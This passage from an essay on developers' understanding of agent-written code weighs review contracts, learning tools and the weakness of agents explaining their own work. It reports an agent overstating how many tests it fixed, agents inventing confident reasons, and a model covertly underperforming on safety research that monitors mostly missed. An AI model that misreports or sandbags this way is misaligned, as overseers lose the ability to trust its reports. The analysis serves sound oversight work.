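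He also asks agents for small interactive programs. When he moved his website to a framework he didn't know, an agent wrote a script to do it, and he could only say that the result looked about right. He then had it build a control panel that let him do the move himself, one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He reports learning about as much as he would have by hand, in much less time. This is one enthusiast's experience, and his employer's product hosts such documents. But the quiz and the control panel both make him do some of the thinking, and just reading an explanation may teach much less. In the Copilot experiment, the students who understood least had spent the most time reading the AI's replies.

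### Contracts that make work easier to review

Another approach is to improve what the agent hands over, rather than what the developer knows. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) compared ordinary requests with "delegation contracts", which list the goal, the files the agent may change, the tests it must run and the evidence it must report. Agents carried out each of ten small tasks at least six times, for 64 runs in total, in a codebase of about 600 lines.

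Reviewers rated the evidence in the agents' reports at 3.90 out of 5 without a contract and 4.73 with one. The rating rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. With a contract, 93% of reports listed the changed files with reasons and 80% mentioned limitations, compared with 7% and 0% without one. The contracts increased the agents' running time by 38%, from about 33 seconds to 45, and the number of tokens (units of text) they processed by 13%.

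However, AI models from the same family as the agents did all 192 reviews. Schmalbach did not measure review time, and the reports under a contract were about twice as long, so a person might take longer to read them. All 64 runs were correct, so the study can't show whether better evidence helps anyone catch bad work.

Neither Schmalbach nor Chou and colleagues measured lasting familiarity. Schmalbach measured nothing about people, and Chou and colleagues tested their participants within the hour, with the map still open. A proper test would ask developers to judge a new change weeks after using the tool, without access to it.

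Such tools may reduce context time even if they leave no lasting knowledge behind. METR's contractor spent about 76 minutes learning what she needed for a five-minute repair. If a good map cut that to 20 minutes, an overseer who had forgotten her system would recover much faster, and a stranger would also learn it faster. The tool would narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders by making outsiders quicker, so a company that relied on it would have less reason to prefer its own developers as reviewers.

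### The case for not knowing the code

Familiarity with code is useful only because it lets a developer judge changes, repair faults and plan new work. If tests check what the software does, other agents find and repair its faults, and a specification records its purpose, then she gains very little from the hours she spends learning the code and could spend them talking to customers instead. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support, since the share of changes that the Claude Code team reverted fell while people were reading less of the code.

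Haldar adds that using the word "debt" prejudges the matter. People take out mortgages and companies borrow to expand. In finance this is called leverage, because it amplifies gains as well as losses. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may be right to skip understanding code it will probably throw away. Haldar's concern is whether the team knows what risk it is taking.

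He also thinks forgetting is the purpose of abstraction. Like some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed, he sees agents as the latest of many steps away from the machine, each of which frightened programmers at the time. On this view, code is becoming another layer people can stop reading, as they stopped reading compiler output.

A weakness in the comparison with compilers is that a specification in ordinary English leaves far more open than a programming language does. A programming language defines what each statement means, so two correct compilers produce programs that behave the same wherever the language specifies the behavior. But two agents could rebuild the refunds module from the same English specification, one with a one-minute wait and the other with a ten-minute wait. Both would satisfy the specification, and perhaps only one would work with the bank. A team could write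 a specification detailed enough to prevent this, but somebody would have to know that the wait matters.

A person overseeing agents can also be compared to a manager. A head of engineering answers for software she has barely read, and few people think this irresponsible. But she relies on engineers who know the code, and she can question several of them separately. An overseer whose agents do all the work has no such engineers. The comparison justifies one person's ignorance only when somebody else on the team knows the system, a case that Tavantzis and colleagues' definition of cognitive debt already allows.

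Haldar does not think most teams can stop supervising agents yet, because agents are good enough to distance people from the code but not good enough to trust. So his argument is mainly about the future of software, and it will get stronger as agents improve.

### Understanding in order to take part, or to answer for the result

Litt says that people need to understand code so that they can "participate" in a project. A project consists of many rounds of work with an agent, and the developer's idea for the next round depends on what she knows about the system. Without a rich set of concepts to think with, she can approve the agent's proposals but has few ideas of her own. Litt agrees that agents are getting better at checking their own work, and that this would gradually remove the need for human understanding if checking were its only purpose.

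This fits Willison's account of no longer being able to decide where to take his own projects, but it doesn't show how deep the understanding has to go. To suggest letting customers pay in instalments, the billing developer needs to know how payments, refunds and invoices depend on one another, but probably not how each function works. Although Haldar wrote his essay partly in answer to Litt, his advice to understand the right layer for the decision at hand is compatible with this. They differ more in practice, since Litt still reads the diff after reading the explanation.

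Accountability is another reason to understand the code. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that nobody can punish an AI, so a person must answer for what it does, and that people cannot be responsible for what they don't understand. Osmani (2026), in *Choose the work, own the verdict*, wants engineers to take responsibility for the evidence and understanding behind whatever ships.

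Ewerlöf sees no strict need to read the code of personal tools, prototypes or throwaway automation, because their users can tolerate failure. He also exempts software built to cause harm. For other software, he thinks the effort should depend on how many people a fault would affect, how far it could spread, how well the team has contained it, and how soon somebody would notice. Finance is among his examples of fields with little tolerance for mistakes. Refunding customers twice is expensive, and the company may not notice until it does its accounts.

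Ewerlöf also doubts that language models can write decent code, which is hard to reconcile with how much working software agents now produce. The argument from accountability doesn't depend on that doubt, but it doesn't show that the accountable person must know the code herself. Company directors answer for many things they don't understand in detail, and they manage by getting reliable evidence from others. Accountability gives a person a strong motive to have such evidence, but she needs to know the code only if she can't get the evidence another way.

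### Explanations from the system under review

The easiest way for an overseer to find out what a change does and why is to ask the agent, which gives a clear answer within seconds. But if the agent misunderstood the task when it wrote the code, it may well repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation. It may also make up a reason. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues considers a confident invented reason worse than an admission that the AI doesn't know.

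In an invented example, one change in ten has a serious fault, and explanations never raise false alarms. If an independent reviewer's explanation would reveal 80% of the faults, a change with a clean explanation has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If the agent's own explanation would reveal only 20% of them, because it usually repeats the agent's mistake, the chance is about 8%. The overseer reads an equally reassuring text in both cases, but in the second the risk is only slightly below the original 10%.

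Several of the remedies have this weakness. In Rasoi, the coding agent that made the changes also draws the map of them, though one participant valued the map as a check that did not rely only on the agent's explanation. The map can still reveal an unexpected change, as it did with the deleted warning sound, but an agent that overlooked a dependency when writing the code could also leave it off the map. In Kasibatla and colleagues' tool, separate copies of one agent write the tests and the code. In Schmalbach's study, one agent reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three AI reviewers noticed the error because they could compare the report with other evidence.

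An agent may also do poor work without admitting it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done this on some safety research. Staff noticed the odd work, but the company's automated monitors mostly missed it.

Some evidence about a codebase doesn't depend on the agents that wrote it. An ordinary program can list which functions call which, without a model. Schmalbach checked the agents' work with hidden tests, and checked the agents' own tests by planting a defect and seeing whether the tests failed. One developer in the study by Chou and colleagues wanted to write tests that were hidden from the agent. A model from another company can also help, though it may have learned similar habits from similar data.

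A person who knows the system can also check the agent's work independently, provided she did not learn the system from the agent. If an overseer relearns the refunds module from an agent's explanation, she may adopt its mistakes and then judge the next change by them. She may feel she knows that module as well as the payments module, which she wrote, but her knowledge of it is a less reliable basis for checking the agent's work.

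She can make it stronger by testing it against something the agent didn't write. For example, she could send two refund attempts a minute apart to the bank's test server and see whether the bank pays twice. But to think of that test, she has to suspect that the bank might, which she does because she remembers what happened with the payments module.
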